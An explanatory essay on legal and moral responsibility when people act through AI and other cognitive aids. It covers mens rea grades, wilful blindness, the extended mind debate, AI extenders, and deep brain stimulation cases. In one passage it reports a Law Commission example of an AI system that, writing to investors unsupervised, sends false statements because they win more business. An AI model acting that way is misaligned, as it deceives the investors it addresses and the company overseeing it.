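# Responsibility and intent when a person acts through an AI cognitive aid

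## Intent, capacity, consent and cognitive aids: the basic concepts

A cognitive aid is a device or program that does part of a person's remembering, writing, attending, planning or judging, while the person remains the one who acts. Diaries and pocket calculators are cognitive aids, and so are chatbots, writing assistants and medical apps, which do far more of this work. Criminal law and the law of medical treatment still depend on a person's state of mind. A court has to decide what a defendant intended or knew before convicting them of murder, and a doctor has to judge whether a patient understood the choice before relying on their agreement to surgery. When a program has supplied part of the knowledge or understanding, someone has to work out which parts the person had in mind and which were only displayed by the program.

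*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, notes that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Where an offence requires knowledge, a court has to find that a person had it. A user who never scrolled down to a warning at the bottom of an app's answer did not know of it, though failing to read it may itself be a fault. All the cases that follow concern the user's responsibility. The liability of the company that made the aid matters only where it changes the user's share.

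### The four grades of fault

Most crimes have two parts, a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US state legislatures, sorts guilty states of mind into four grades, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. These grades replace older words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*.

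One invented case can illustrate all four concepts. A woman looks after her elderly father at home and gives him liquid morphine for pain. One evening she asks an app for a safe dose, and it displays a figure ten times too high. She measures out that dose, he drinks it, and he dies. The observable events are the same in every version of the case.

She acts purposely if his death is her aim. The Code requires a "conscious object" and sets no minimum probability. If she thinks the figure looks high, hopes it will kill him and gives it for that reason, she acts purposely, even though she is far from sure it will work.

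She acts with knowledge if she does not aim to kill him but is aware that his death is practically certain. Suppose she worked as a nurse for thirty years and knows the dose will almost certainly kill him. She gives it anyway because nothing weaker will stop his pain.

Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. In this version, she notices that the figure is far larger than the one on the bottle, and this worries her. She could ring a pharmacist, but she is tired and gives the dose.

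The carer is negligent if she should be aware of the risk but is not. The correct dose is on the label in her hand, and she does not look at it because the app has always been right before. Her failure is a crime only if it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

In another version of the case, she compares the app's figure with the label and is not at fault, because the two match only through the pharmacist's misprint. The Code has no special rule for mistakes that come from a machine. Any mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. So if she honestly believed the dose was safe, she did not kill knowingly. Whether she killed negligently depends on what she should have checked.

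Under the Model Penal Code, the charge depends on the defendant's mental state. A purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a reckless one is usually manslaughter, and a negligent one is a still lesser offence. If the definition of a crime names no mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so much careless reliance on cognitive aids is not criminal.

The Code also applies these grades separately to each element of an offence. In every version above, the carer gave the medicine on purpose, but her attitude to the death varied. Cognitive aids mostly affect what people believe about circumstances and results, and much less often whether they act on purpose, so a dispute about "intent" in a case involving an AI system is often a dispute about knowledge.

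A mistake about the law is much less likely to be a defence than a mistake about facts. Suppose the carer asks a chatbot whether she may pass leftover morphine to a neighbour, and it confidently and wrongly answers yes. Under the Code, not knowing that conduct is criminal is generally no defence, unless the person reasonably relied on an official statement of the law, such as a statute, a judicial decision or an interpretation by the public body responsible. A commercial chatbot's answer is none of these. An answer from a chatbot run by the responsible agency would be a harder case.

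### Foresight, suspicion and earlier choices

Civil-law systems, such as those of Germany and South Korea, define intent more broadly. Under the doctrine of dolus eventualis, a person intends a result if she foresees it as possible, accepts that it may happen and acts anyway, even if she does not want it or think it likely. The carer who saw the strange figure and thought "if he dies, he dies" would be reckless under the Code, but in these systems she could be convicted of an intentional killing.

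Foresight is difficult to assess when software behaves unpredictably. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, discusses Beck's doubt about whether an abstract sense that a system might do damage is enough for intent. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot has that sense. *AI and the Law* describes a similar difficulty with recklessness. In its example, a company lets an AI system write to investors with no human check, and the system starts sending false statements because they win more business. The company knew the system was writing to investors but did not know of any particular false statement. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of falsehood and took it unreasonably. Similarly, a carer who knows only that apps sometimes make mistakes has a less specific awareness of risk than one who thinks tonight's figure looks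 wrong.

Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation, and many courts treat it as knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that the fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer in that case copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer for an opinion on patents without mentioning the copying. People can do the same with a chatbot. The carer might leave her father's kidney disease out of her question because she suspects that mentioning it would change the answer.

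Justice Kennedy, dissenting, objected that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that a person who has concluded that a fact is not so does not know it. The *Model Penal Code* partly meets this objection. It counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Under that exception, if the carer suspects that the dose is lethal, asks a second app and sincerely believes its reassuring answer, she no longer has the knowledge, although she may have been negligent in believing it.

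Prior fault is blame for an earlier choice that led to a later loss of control or understanding. A driver in the middle of a seizure performs no voluntary act, but if he knew he was prone to seizures, a prosecutor can rely on his decision to drive. Similar reasoning could apply to someone who sets up an automatic system she does not understand and then cannot stop it.

Innocent agency covers offences that one person commits through another who is not guilty. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press gives the example of a postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency* describes a case closer to the carer's. A mother wanted her baby dead and asked a nurse to give it poison. The nurse did not, but a five-year-old boy found the vial and gave the fatal dose. The law treats his act as the mother's. The carer could be in the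 boy's position if a relative who wanted the old man dead had tampered with the app.

### Moral, criminal and civil responsibility

On most philosophical accounts, moral responsibility depends on controlling the act and understanding what one is doing. Legal liability does not follow moral responsibility exactly. If two people caring for their fathers ignore the same label and only one father dies, both carers are equally careless, but only the one whose father died can face a homicide charge. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongful use of an AI tool even if the employer did nothing wrong. The article summarises a statement on English civil law that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led initiative, published in July 2026. Whittaker is a lawyer who sat on the taskforce's expert group.

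Criminal courts punish and require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts mostly order compensation and require the claimant to show only that her account is more likely than not. The civil standard of fault is also lower, requiring only a failure to take reasonable care, whereas criminal negligence under the Code requires a gross failure. The carer who never looked at the bottle might therefore escape prosecution and still owe damages.

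According to Whittaker, English law is likely to hold a careless user of AI liable for foreseeable harm. Professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or do not test its output properly. They may also be negligent if they do not use AI where a competent colleague would have, so the standard of care can change as the tools spread.

### Capacity and consent

While fault concerns what people do, capacity and consent concern what they decide, often about what others may do to them. Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the usual tests, a person must understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The carer's father might well be able to choose between two painkillers but not to decide whether to sell his house, or he might be clear in the morning and confused by evening.

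Valid consent is agreement by someone who has capacity, has adequate information and is free of coercion. It affects who is responsible for the outcome. If a surgeon explains the risks of an operation, obtains valid consent and operates with proper care, the surgeon is not to blame when one of those risks occurs. Without valid consent, the same operation can be unlawful even if it goes well.

An aid can help with each part of this by putting the explanation into plain words, repeating it an hour later or turning small movements into speech. It can also undermine the consent, for example if the plain-language version omits a serious risk or the speech program produces an answer the patient did not choose.

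### What the aid takes over

How much a user's reliance on an aid matters depends partly on which part of the work the aid does. The carer could use six kinds of aid, and each would leave her with different work to do.

| The aid's work | In the carer's case | What is left to her |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | A note on her phone holds the prescribed dose | Entering it correctly and updating it |
| Informing | A chatbot answers a question about the maximum daily dose | Deciding whether the answer is reliable and fits her father |
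| Drafting | A writing assistant composes instructions for the night nurse | Reading the text before she hands it over |
| Watching | A sensor sounds an alarm when his breathing slows | Responding, and looking in on him even when it is silent |
| Recommending | A dosing app advises a particular amount now | Deciding whether to follow the advice |
| Acting | A pump calculates the dose and delivers it | Setting it up, supervising it and stopping it |

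One system can do several of these jobs in a single conversation. Philosophers who accept the extended mind thesis, which holds that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, might count the phone note as part of the carer's own memory. The pump is a borderline cognitive aid because she no longer performs the last step. Her responsibility then rests on how she set it up and supervised it. According to Sachoulidou, Kaiafa-Gbandi, another criminal lawyer, holds that people legally obliged to supervise a system and interrupt it when it becomes dangerous should stay liable. Sachoulidou adds the condition that they have real control over events, which they can lose through long passive monitoring or a lack of time to react.

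Passive monitoring is hard for psychological reasons too. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. *AI and the Law* uses a separate term, automation complacency, for when an operator starts to assume that a system is infallible and watches it less.

Recklessness requires that the user notice the risk, and a user who trusts the app completely does not notice it. Her trust can therefore reduce her fault from recklessness to negligence, which is not enough for criminal liability for many offences. Whether she was negligent depends on how reasonable her trust was, and so on how good the app is and how easily she could have checked it, for example by taking a few seconds to read a label.

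### What an aid can do to the user's responsibility

An aid can leave the user's responsibility where it was, reduce or move it, or add to it.

Using an AI aid often makes no difference to a person's responsibility. If the carer wants her father dead and asks an app for a lethal dose, the app does what a pharmacology textbook would have done. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to US criminal law for practitioners, calls the analysis of such a user's liability "essentially unchanged" by AI, just as a human accomplice's help would not reduce the main offender's guilt.

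Users are less to blame when they relied on the aid honestly and with good reason. In civil law, some of the blame may also shift to the developer. According to Whittaker, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable in negligence, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, reporting on the same statement, adds that the developer's liability becomes more likely the more a system can do without human input. A carer who relied on an app sold for home dosing may therefore be able to share liability with the developer, while one who asked a general chatbot may not. Even when the developer is at fault, the carer can still be liable for her own carelessness.

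An aid can also make the user's position worse. Choosing a tool that is plainly unfit for the task, or switching off its warnings, can be the careless act. Aids also keep records. Justice Kennedy pointed out in his dissent from the US Supreme Court ruling that a jury "lacks direct access to the defendant's mind" and must often infer knowledge from conduct. A chat history gives the jury much more evidence. If the carer had asked the night before how much morphine would kill a man of eighty, prosecutors would have evidence of purpose or knowledge that footage from a kitchen camera could not provide. The chat history might instead be her best defence if she had asked whether the dose was too high and been falsely reassured.

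## Otto's notebook and whether an aid can be part of the mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) used a story about a man and his notebook to defend the thesis that an aid can be part of a person's mind. Philosophers have argued about it ever since. If the thesis is right and the dose saved on the carer's phone is part of her memory, she might know the dose even on an evening when she never opened the note.

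### Inga, Otto and the parity principle

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He checks the notebook, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there too.

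Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. This is a standing belief, one a person holds without having it in mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had the same standing belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They reject the alternative view that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. In their view this adds a pointless step, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and he differs from Otto only in what his notebook contains.

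Clark and Chalmers' general rule, which later writers call the parity principle, is that a process outside the body is part of someone's thinking if we would call it that without hesitation if it happened inside the head. One of their examples comes from the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers would count the turning as thinking if a brain implant did it, so they also count it as thinking when a player does it with the button.

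Clark and Chalmers think only some written records can count as part of a person's mind, and they point to four features of Otto's notebook. First, it is constantly available, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it. Second, he can get at the information easily. Third, he automatically endorses what he reads. Fourth, he consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down. They regard the first three features as crucial and the fourth as arguable, because people may acquire beliefs subliminally or when their memory is tampered with. The case for calling something a belief weakens gradually as these features drop away.

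### Is a tool that shapes thinking part of it?

In the philosopher Gertler's step-by-step version of the argument, the first premise is that the records in the notebook play the same causal role in Otto's behaviour as ordinary beliefs do. Critics have attacked both this premise and the conclusion Clark and Chalmers draw from it.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a thing can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but the bending does not extend into the room. Otto's notebook may likewise affect his thinking from outside. Adams and Aizawa add that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink marks have meaning only by convention.

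Clark replied that he never meant connection alone to be enough. He argued that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of the work it does once Otto can use it. A single neuron does not think either, but it belongs to the mind because of its place in a larger system. On meaning, he noted that people also think in conventional symbols, as when they picture a written sum. This reply does not prove Adams and Aizawa wrong, since they can still deny that doing the work of a belief is enough to make something a belief.

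Robert Rupert proposed a more cautious account, in which thinking is "embedded", meaning it happens inside the head but depends heavily on things outside it. This explains Otto's walk just as well without a new theory of where minds end. Rupert also pointed out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. People who have learned one list of word pairs find it harder to learn a second list that reuses the same first words, but they can write the second list in a notebook as easily as the first.

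Defenders answer that such details are irrelevant to whether someone believes something. Clark and Chalmers describe Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. She is slow to recall where the museum is, yet she clearly believes it is on 53rd Street. This is a fair answer to the point about quirks, but it does not address Rupert's claim that the simpler theory explains as much. The embedded account also suits lawyers better in one respect, because it separates what a person had in mind from what was merely written down nearby.

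### A memory app and a chatbot

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with two programs on his phone. One is a memory app that stores his notes word for word and finds them when he asks. The other is a chatbot that writes a new answer each time.

| Condition | Memory app | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Passes if he carries the phone and consults the app out of habit | Passes only if he rarely acts without asking it |
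| Easy access | Passes, apart from a flat battery or a lapsed subscription | Passes for speed, but the same question may bring a different answer tomorrow |
| Automatic endorsement | Passes, because he trusts his own notes | Passes if he accepts every answer, fails if he checks them |
| Past endorsement | Passes for anything he typed in himself | Fails for new text, which he has never seen before |

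Short interruptions in access do not matter much, since Inga cannot consult her memory while asleep any more than Otto can read his notebook in the shower. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that some computer files might qualify as part of the mind, but that the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" unless the user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting. Many people now use chatbots with something like that reliance, skill and trust.

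The third condition, automatic endorsement, conflicts with careful use of a chatbot. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built their thinking partly out of tools, and that they now need to become better at judging what to trust and when. A user who follows this sensible advice stops endorsing the chatbot's answers automatically, which makes it a weaker candidate for being part of her mind. A user who believes every answer best meets the condition, but she is also the most likely to be negligent.

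Past endorsement is important for the law, even though its place on the list is doubtful. Without it, text that a person has never read could count as something she already believes. Clark and Chalmers ask whether a reader believes the contents of a page before reading it. A court that dropped the condition might find that a user knew about a warning in an answer she never scrolled through. The same problem can arise if the memory app starts to summarise. Suppose Otto typed "stop the blue pills if dizzy" and the app shortens this to "stop the blue pills". He endorsed only the first instruction, although both appear under his name.

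A chatbot that fails as a store of beliefs might still be part of a process of thinking, as the Tetris button is. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) distinguish someone who outsources a translation, by submitting a whole novel and collecting the result, from someone who extends her own ability, by working through the text with the program, leaving it the easy passages and correcting its errors. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also note that the parity principle relies on comparison with what a brain could do, so it gives little guidance on a tool that does something no brain can.

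In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), the philosopher Orestis Palermos replaces the comparison with a different test. He suggests that a device becomes part of someone's thinking only if the device and the person keep affecting each other during the task. This rules out desks and desk lamps. It could also reverse the results in the table, since a long exchange with a chatbot involves more of this mutual influence than one glance at a stored note.

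Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and directs from within and what an external process contributes. The word fits a paragraph that a writer asked for and approved but did not compose. Whether she meant every claim in the paragraph is a separate question, which depends on what she read and understood before she used it.

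### The altered notebook

Otto goes swimming and hangs his grey coat on peg 12. He writes the number in his notebook and leaves the notebook on the bench. While he is in the water, someone changes the 12 to 17. Otto comes back, reads the entry, takes a similar grey coat from peg 17 and goes home with a stranger's wallet in the pocket.

Theft under the *Model Penal Code* requires a purpose to deprive another person of property, and the Code gives a defence to anyone who did not know that the property was someone else's. If the notebook is a tool, the false note deceived Otto when he read it. If it is part of his mind, his belief may have changed earlier, while he was still swimming. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss a similar case in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, in which an intruder seems to change Otto's belief by altering the museum's address while he sleeps. Clark and Chalmers leave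 open whether a belief requires past endorsement. If it does, Otto did not believe the new entry until he read it, because he had never accepted the number 17.

Otto lacks the mens rea for theft regardless of when his belief changed, because by the time he takes the coat off the peg, he has read the entry and sincerely thinks the coat is his. Inga would also lack it if a drug had given her a false memory of peg 17.

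The two readings can differ when Otto does not look in his notebook. Suppose nobody has altered it, and he takes the coat from peg 17 on a hunch. On the tool reading, he did not know where his own coat was. On the extended reading, a prosecutor could argue that he did know, because the right number was in the notebook all along. This is a poor argument for convicting him, because a standing belief that never came to mind does not show what he was trying to do. Inga can also fail to think of a fact stored in her memory, and if she absent-mindedly walks off with the wrong coat, she has no purpose of taking someone else's.

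Carelessness is a slightly different issue and could matter in a civil claim. On the tool reading, it is natural to ask whether Otto should have left the notebook unattended and then trusted it. On the extended reading, expecting him to check the notebook is like expecting Inga to check her memory, which people seldom do without a reason. But the same things, such as unfamiliar handwriting or sleeves that are too short, would give him a reason to check on both readings.

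Otto could also deceive himself. Suppose he notices the stranger's wallet, writes down "my coat: peg 17" and counts on forgetting that he made it up. When he takes the coat an hour later, he honestly believes it is his. A prosecutor would then argue prior fault, based on his purpose when he wrote the entry. That argument would work whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

If someone else altered the entry to make the stranger lose the coat, Otto is an innocent agent, like the boy who gave the baby poison, and the tamperer can be guilty of theft on either reading. If the tamperer meant it as a joke and expected the coat to come straight back, there may be no theft. Even then, the tamperer has wronged Otto, by deceiving him and doing trivial damage to his property on the tool reading, or by altering his mind without his knowledge on the extended reading.

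### Responsibility and AI extenders

Otto wrote every line of his notebook himself, whereas an AI system contributes work that its user did not do and may not understand. An AI extender is an AI system coupled so closely to a user that it may count as part of the user's cognition. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define extenders partly by the effect of losing them. The user loses all the benefit, and she ends up worse off than before she had the extender if her own skill has declined in the meantime.

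Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A extended by a system E, and A + E for a person and a system working as a team. The members of a team can share credit and blame, but the extended person is a single individual, who should own what she creates and would plausibly remain responsible for what she does. They note that companies could exploit this distinction. A manufacturer could use the software licence to put responsibility on the user, and a firm that is not allowed to run an autonomous system could seat a person in front of it and describe her as extended. They ask, but do not answer, who is responsible when a doctor extended by a diagnostic system makes a mistake.

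Clowes and colleagues give the example of Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system to assess candidates. The system turns out to discriminate by sex or ethnicity. If it is only a tool, they suggest, attention falls on its developer, because the software is opaque and Janet merely used it. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions come from her own thinking, and she seems responsible for them. They support the second conclusion with the case of Anna, an architect who uses computer-aided design software. People credit Anna, not the software company, for her designs.

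Neither conclusion follows so easily. Even if the system is only a tool, Janet can be at fault for choosing it carelessly or ignoring signs of bias. And people are not always to blame for faults in their own minds, especially faults they had no way of discovering. Anna earns her credit through skill and control, which she has whether or not the software is part of her. Janet's share of the blame should likewise depend on what she could find out about the system and whether she could overrule it. *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription* (2016) takes this approach, comparing extended agents with people who act at an epistemic disadvantage, meaning that they know less than they need to.

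Heinrichs (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds* that the extended mind thesis produces counterintuitive results when combined with the usual practice of explaining and evaluating the behaviour of individuals. He takes this as a rare case of a new technology casting doubt on a philosophical theory. Responsibility often becomes diffuse when several people contribute to a result and each can point to the others. If Janet's mind includes a program that other people designed, the same thing can happen within one person. A court can avoid this difficulty by asking what each human being did and knew, which is also the approach under the tool reading.

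Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask the more basic question of whether an extender can affect someone's fitness to be held responsible at all. On their account, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, work out what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and find the motivation to act on her conclusion. They test these conditions with imaginary devices, most of which are nearly possible with existing technology.

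Three of the devices make their users responsible in an area of life where they were not responsible before. Mari has such severe borderline personality disorder that she cannot choose freely when her emotions run high, until a wearable device improves her impulse control. Riku, who is autistic, wants to respect other people's feelings but cannot recognise them. A smart helmet identifies them for him, so he can now be to blame for ignoring a friend's distress. Lisa knows what she should do but is too depressed to start, so a device monitors her moods and releases chemicals that strengthen her motivation.

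In the other three cases the device does harm. Reko's digital assistant takes over so many daily decisions that he no longer feels in charge of them. Jari buys a memory enhancer that starts giving him vivid memories of things that never happened, and he reasons from them. Sari leaves hard moral choices to a device and gradually stops caring about doing right. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that we cannot judge these three people as before, although much depends on whether they chose the device knowing the risks.

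Jari's case is the closest to Otto's, and the law already covers it, since a person who acts on a false memory has made a mistake of fact. Reko's case is harder to excuse because he can ignore a prompt or delete the app, at least until his own ability to plan has deteriorated. A court would probably ask why he did not.

Telakivi and colleagues treat helpful devices as part of the agent and harmful ones as something outside that holds the agent back. They argue that what makes up a person's cognition is a separate question from what makes up her agency, so this distinction is not just a convenient way to keep the good results and disown the bad. A device might be deeply involved in how Reko thinks and still take control away from him. If they are right, proving that an aid is part of someone's mind would not prove that its output is that person's own decision.

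### Interference as assault or a breach of mental integrity

Palermos and his fellow philosopher Adam Carter have argued that, if the extended mind thesis is true, harming a device that someone has integrated into her thinking could count as assault. Installing malicious software on her laptop would then be more like injuring her than damaging her property. In the article for Cardiff University, Palermos admits that changing the law in this way is highly contentious, and that nobody yet knows how to decide which devices qualify.

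Palermos makes a similar argument about privacy. Information in an integrated phone or laptop might deserve the same protection as information in the brain, perhaps so much that nobody else could ever lawfully read it. Under a rule that strict, if the carer had asked a chatbot how much morphine would kill her father, prosecutors could not use the question against her. Palermos recognises that public safety may sometimes require access, for instance to prevent a terrorist attack.

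A right to mental integrity might also protect an aid like Otto's notebook. Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity", and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has a similar provision. Neither defines mental integrity. Most scholars understand it as protection against interference with the mind without consent, and many of them are thinking of brain implants. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) works out what the right would cover if minds extend beyond the brain. In that case, tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could breach the right, just as chemically erasing Inga's memory would.

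They do not claim that the extended mind thesis is true, and some of the consequences they draw might put readers off it. Prison separates people from their phones and other aids, so imprisonment could breach the right to mental integrity even if the prisoner suffered no further psychological harm. That right would also need a limit on what counts as part of a mind. Critics of the thesis use "cognitive bloat" to name the worry that, without strict conditions, a mind would include almost anything a person uses.

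Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo have written elsewhere that manufacturers should not update or discontinue an extender without the user's informed consent, because altering it is comparable to altering the brain. Clowes and colleagues respond with the example of an app that displays facts about women's basketball, in which the manufacturer discovers a bug that makes some of the facts wrong. Fixing the bug changes what users believe, but they rely on the app to be accurate and would hardly object. Leaving the bug alone might be the greater wrong. The same applies to an update that fixes a security flaw, even if it confuses people used to the old version.

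They also point out that a company cannot respect extended minds without knowing which of its customers have them. To find out, it would have to watch how each customer uses the product, which would invade the privacy the rule was meant to protect. A criminal court would face a similar problem. Whoever changed the number in Otto's notebook may not have known how much he depended on it, in which case they intended to deface a notebook but not to interfere with a mind.

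Other critics reject the comparison between devices and brains. Tesink and colleagues report that DeMarco and Ford see external things as replaceable and believe consciousness remains inside the head, while Buller holds that the boundaries of the body still matter morally even if the mind extends past them. If Otto kept a backup of his memory app, he could restore a deleted note within minutes, whereas Inga has no copy of her memory. But a backup would not help him if someone secretly altered a note, since he would not know there was anything to restore. Legislators could protect him by making it an offence to tamper with a disabled person's memory aid and setting the penalty by the harm it causes, without deciding where his mind ends.

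## The patient whose brain stimulator changed his behaviour

The mood and impulse devices that Telakivi and colleagues discuss are imaginary, but surgeons have been implanting a real device with some of the same effects for about thirty years. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a stimulator under the skin of the chest sends current to electrodes deep in the brain. Most patients have Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder that drugs no longer control. The stimulator doesn't remember or plan for the patient, so it is only marginally a cognitive aid, but it can change the person who does the remembering and planning.

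### A choice between two institutions

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in his subthalamic nucleus. Three years after the operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent.

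When his doctors adjusted the current, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal. But his Parkinson's symptoms worsened so much that he could not leave his bed, and no setting in between preserved both his judgement and his mobility. Leentjens, Horstkötter and De Wert later explained, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), that the range between too little current and too much had narrowed as the disease advanced.

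The patient could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. After an ethical review, the doctors let him decide, and they relied on the answer he gave with the stimulation off, when they considered him competent. He chose the ward and was legally committed, as he wished.

The man was therefore competent when he chose to become incompetent. If the doctors had asked him while he was manic, they could not have relied on his answer. He was not in a neutral position without stimulation either, because he was lying immobile while he considered a treatment that would let him move. That does not invalidate his consent, since nobody thinks severe pain disqualifies people from consenting to an operation that will end it.

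The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient might have felt more authentic with the current on and found his unstimulated life alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* criticises this as speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation rather than on anything he said. Wanting to get out of bed would explain his choice just as well.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, conclude from the case that if a patient with a stimulator lacks the capacity to make a decision, doctors should try switching the device to its other state and asking again. Sometimes "on" is the better state, as it is for their invented patient Margaret, who has epilepsy. Without stimulation, her seizures stop her from retaining and weighing complicated information. Most effects of the current wear off within hours, although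 the electrodes leave some permanent scarring.

They recommend asking patients twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off, even when the patients are competent. Another invented patient, Ruth, has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, she is in low spirits and prefers a simple operation that will leave the cancer in place, but with it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She understands her options and has capacity both times, so the usual capacity test would not reveal that the stimulation had affected her choice.

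Stimulation could also make someone bolder without making him incompetent. If he then drove too fast or gambled with a client's savings, he would find it hard to argue that he could not understand or control what he was doing.

### Identity, competence and responsibility

Laura Klaming and the philosopher Pim Haselager analysed such cases by asking whether a patient still experiences himself as the same person through time (psychological continuity), whether he is legally responsible for damage he causes after his personality changes, and whether he is mentally competent to agree to start, continue or stop the treatment. In their view, DBS can disrupt psychological continuity in some patients, and this disruption can affect competence and raise doubts about responsibility.

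Leentjens and colleagues reject the idea that DBS literally turns a patient into someone else. A defence lawyer might use that idea to argue that a different person ran up the Dutch patient's debts. DBS may alter a patient's narrative identity, meaning his values, social roles and understanding of his own life, but divorce and bereavement do too. Françoise Baylis, in *I Am Who I Am* (2013), calls the claim that DBS threatens personal identity "either false, misdirected or trivially true", partly because identity is always changing. Nyholm and O'Neill, in *Deep brain stimulation, continuity over time, and the true self*, argue that the debate focuses too narrowly on continuity and overlooks other questions about the self.

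Continuity with a person's past character is not much help to a criminal court. A quiet man who joins a violent movement at forty may have broken completely with his past, but he is still guilty of the crimes he commits for it. However, a sudden break soon after a doctor adjusts the stimulator's current is useful evidence, because it gives the court a reason to ask whether the patient had lost control, or whether the current had given him desires he would not otherwise have had.

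Finding a patient incompetent to make a medical decision does not settle whether he is responsible for his other actions. A manic patient who takes a wallet, for example, may be unable to weigh the risks of his treatment and still know that the wallet belongs to someone else.

### Loss of control

The 2004 report mentions debts but no crime. Suppose the patient had also persuaded a neighbour to lend him €20,000 by showing her a forged business contract, and had then lost the money in a casino. If the mania had convinced him that the contract was genuine, he would not have knowingly deceived her. If he knew it was forged, he had the mens rea for fraud, because he lied to get her money. The stimulation may have helped to produce that purpose, but he still had it. He would then need an excuse, which is a reason not to blame someone who did the act with the required state of mind.

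Loss of control is the most familiar excuse. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant is not responsible if mental disease or defect left him without substantial capacity to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to keep it within the law. Mania caused by a stimulator might meet this test. Most philosophers who write about deep brain stimulation and blame are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if everything they do has earlier causes. Zawadzki (2023) writes in *Is punishment backward?* that even the strictest compatibilists accept that a patient is less responsible if stimulation causes psychosis, severe cognitive decline or a loss of the ability to plan and regulate behaviour.

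Most side effects are less extreme. Zawadzki lists compulsive gambling, hypersexuality and aggression among those that doctors have reported. A patient with a strong urge to gamble can still have some control, and one who visits the casino only when his wife is away evidently does. Forging a contract also takes patience, so the Dutch patient would have a better excuse for an impulsive bet than for the fraud that paid for it.

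A case involving a brain tumour is a clearer example of lost control. Klaming and Koops (2012), in *Neuroscientific Evidence and Criminal Responsibility in the Netherlands*, retell the case of a 40-year-old man who suddenly developed paedophilic urges. A judge gave him the choice of a treatment programme for sexual addiction or jail. He knew that his behaviour was wrong and badly wanted to stay out of prison, but he could not control himself, and the programme expelled him. Just before he was due to go to prison, doctors examined him for severe headaches and found a tumour the size of an egg. The urges disappeared after surgeons removed it, and he completed the programme. About a year later he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had grown back, and the urges went away again after surgeons removed it.

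The repetition makes it hard to doubt that the tumour caused the urges. With a stimulator, doctors could often run a similar test in an afternoon by turning the current down and up. But finding a cause for someone's behaviour does not automatically excuse it. Klaming and Koops point out that most people with frontal lobe damage never show criminal tendencies. The man with the tumour has a stronger excuse because there is evidence that he tried to stop and failed, even with prison as the alternative.

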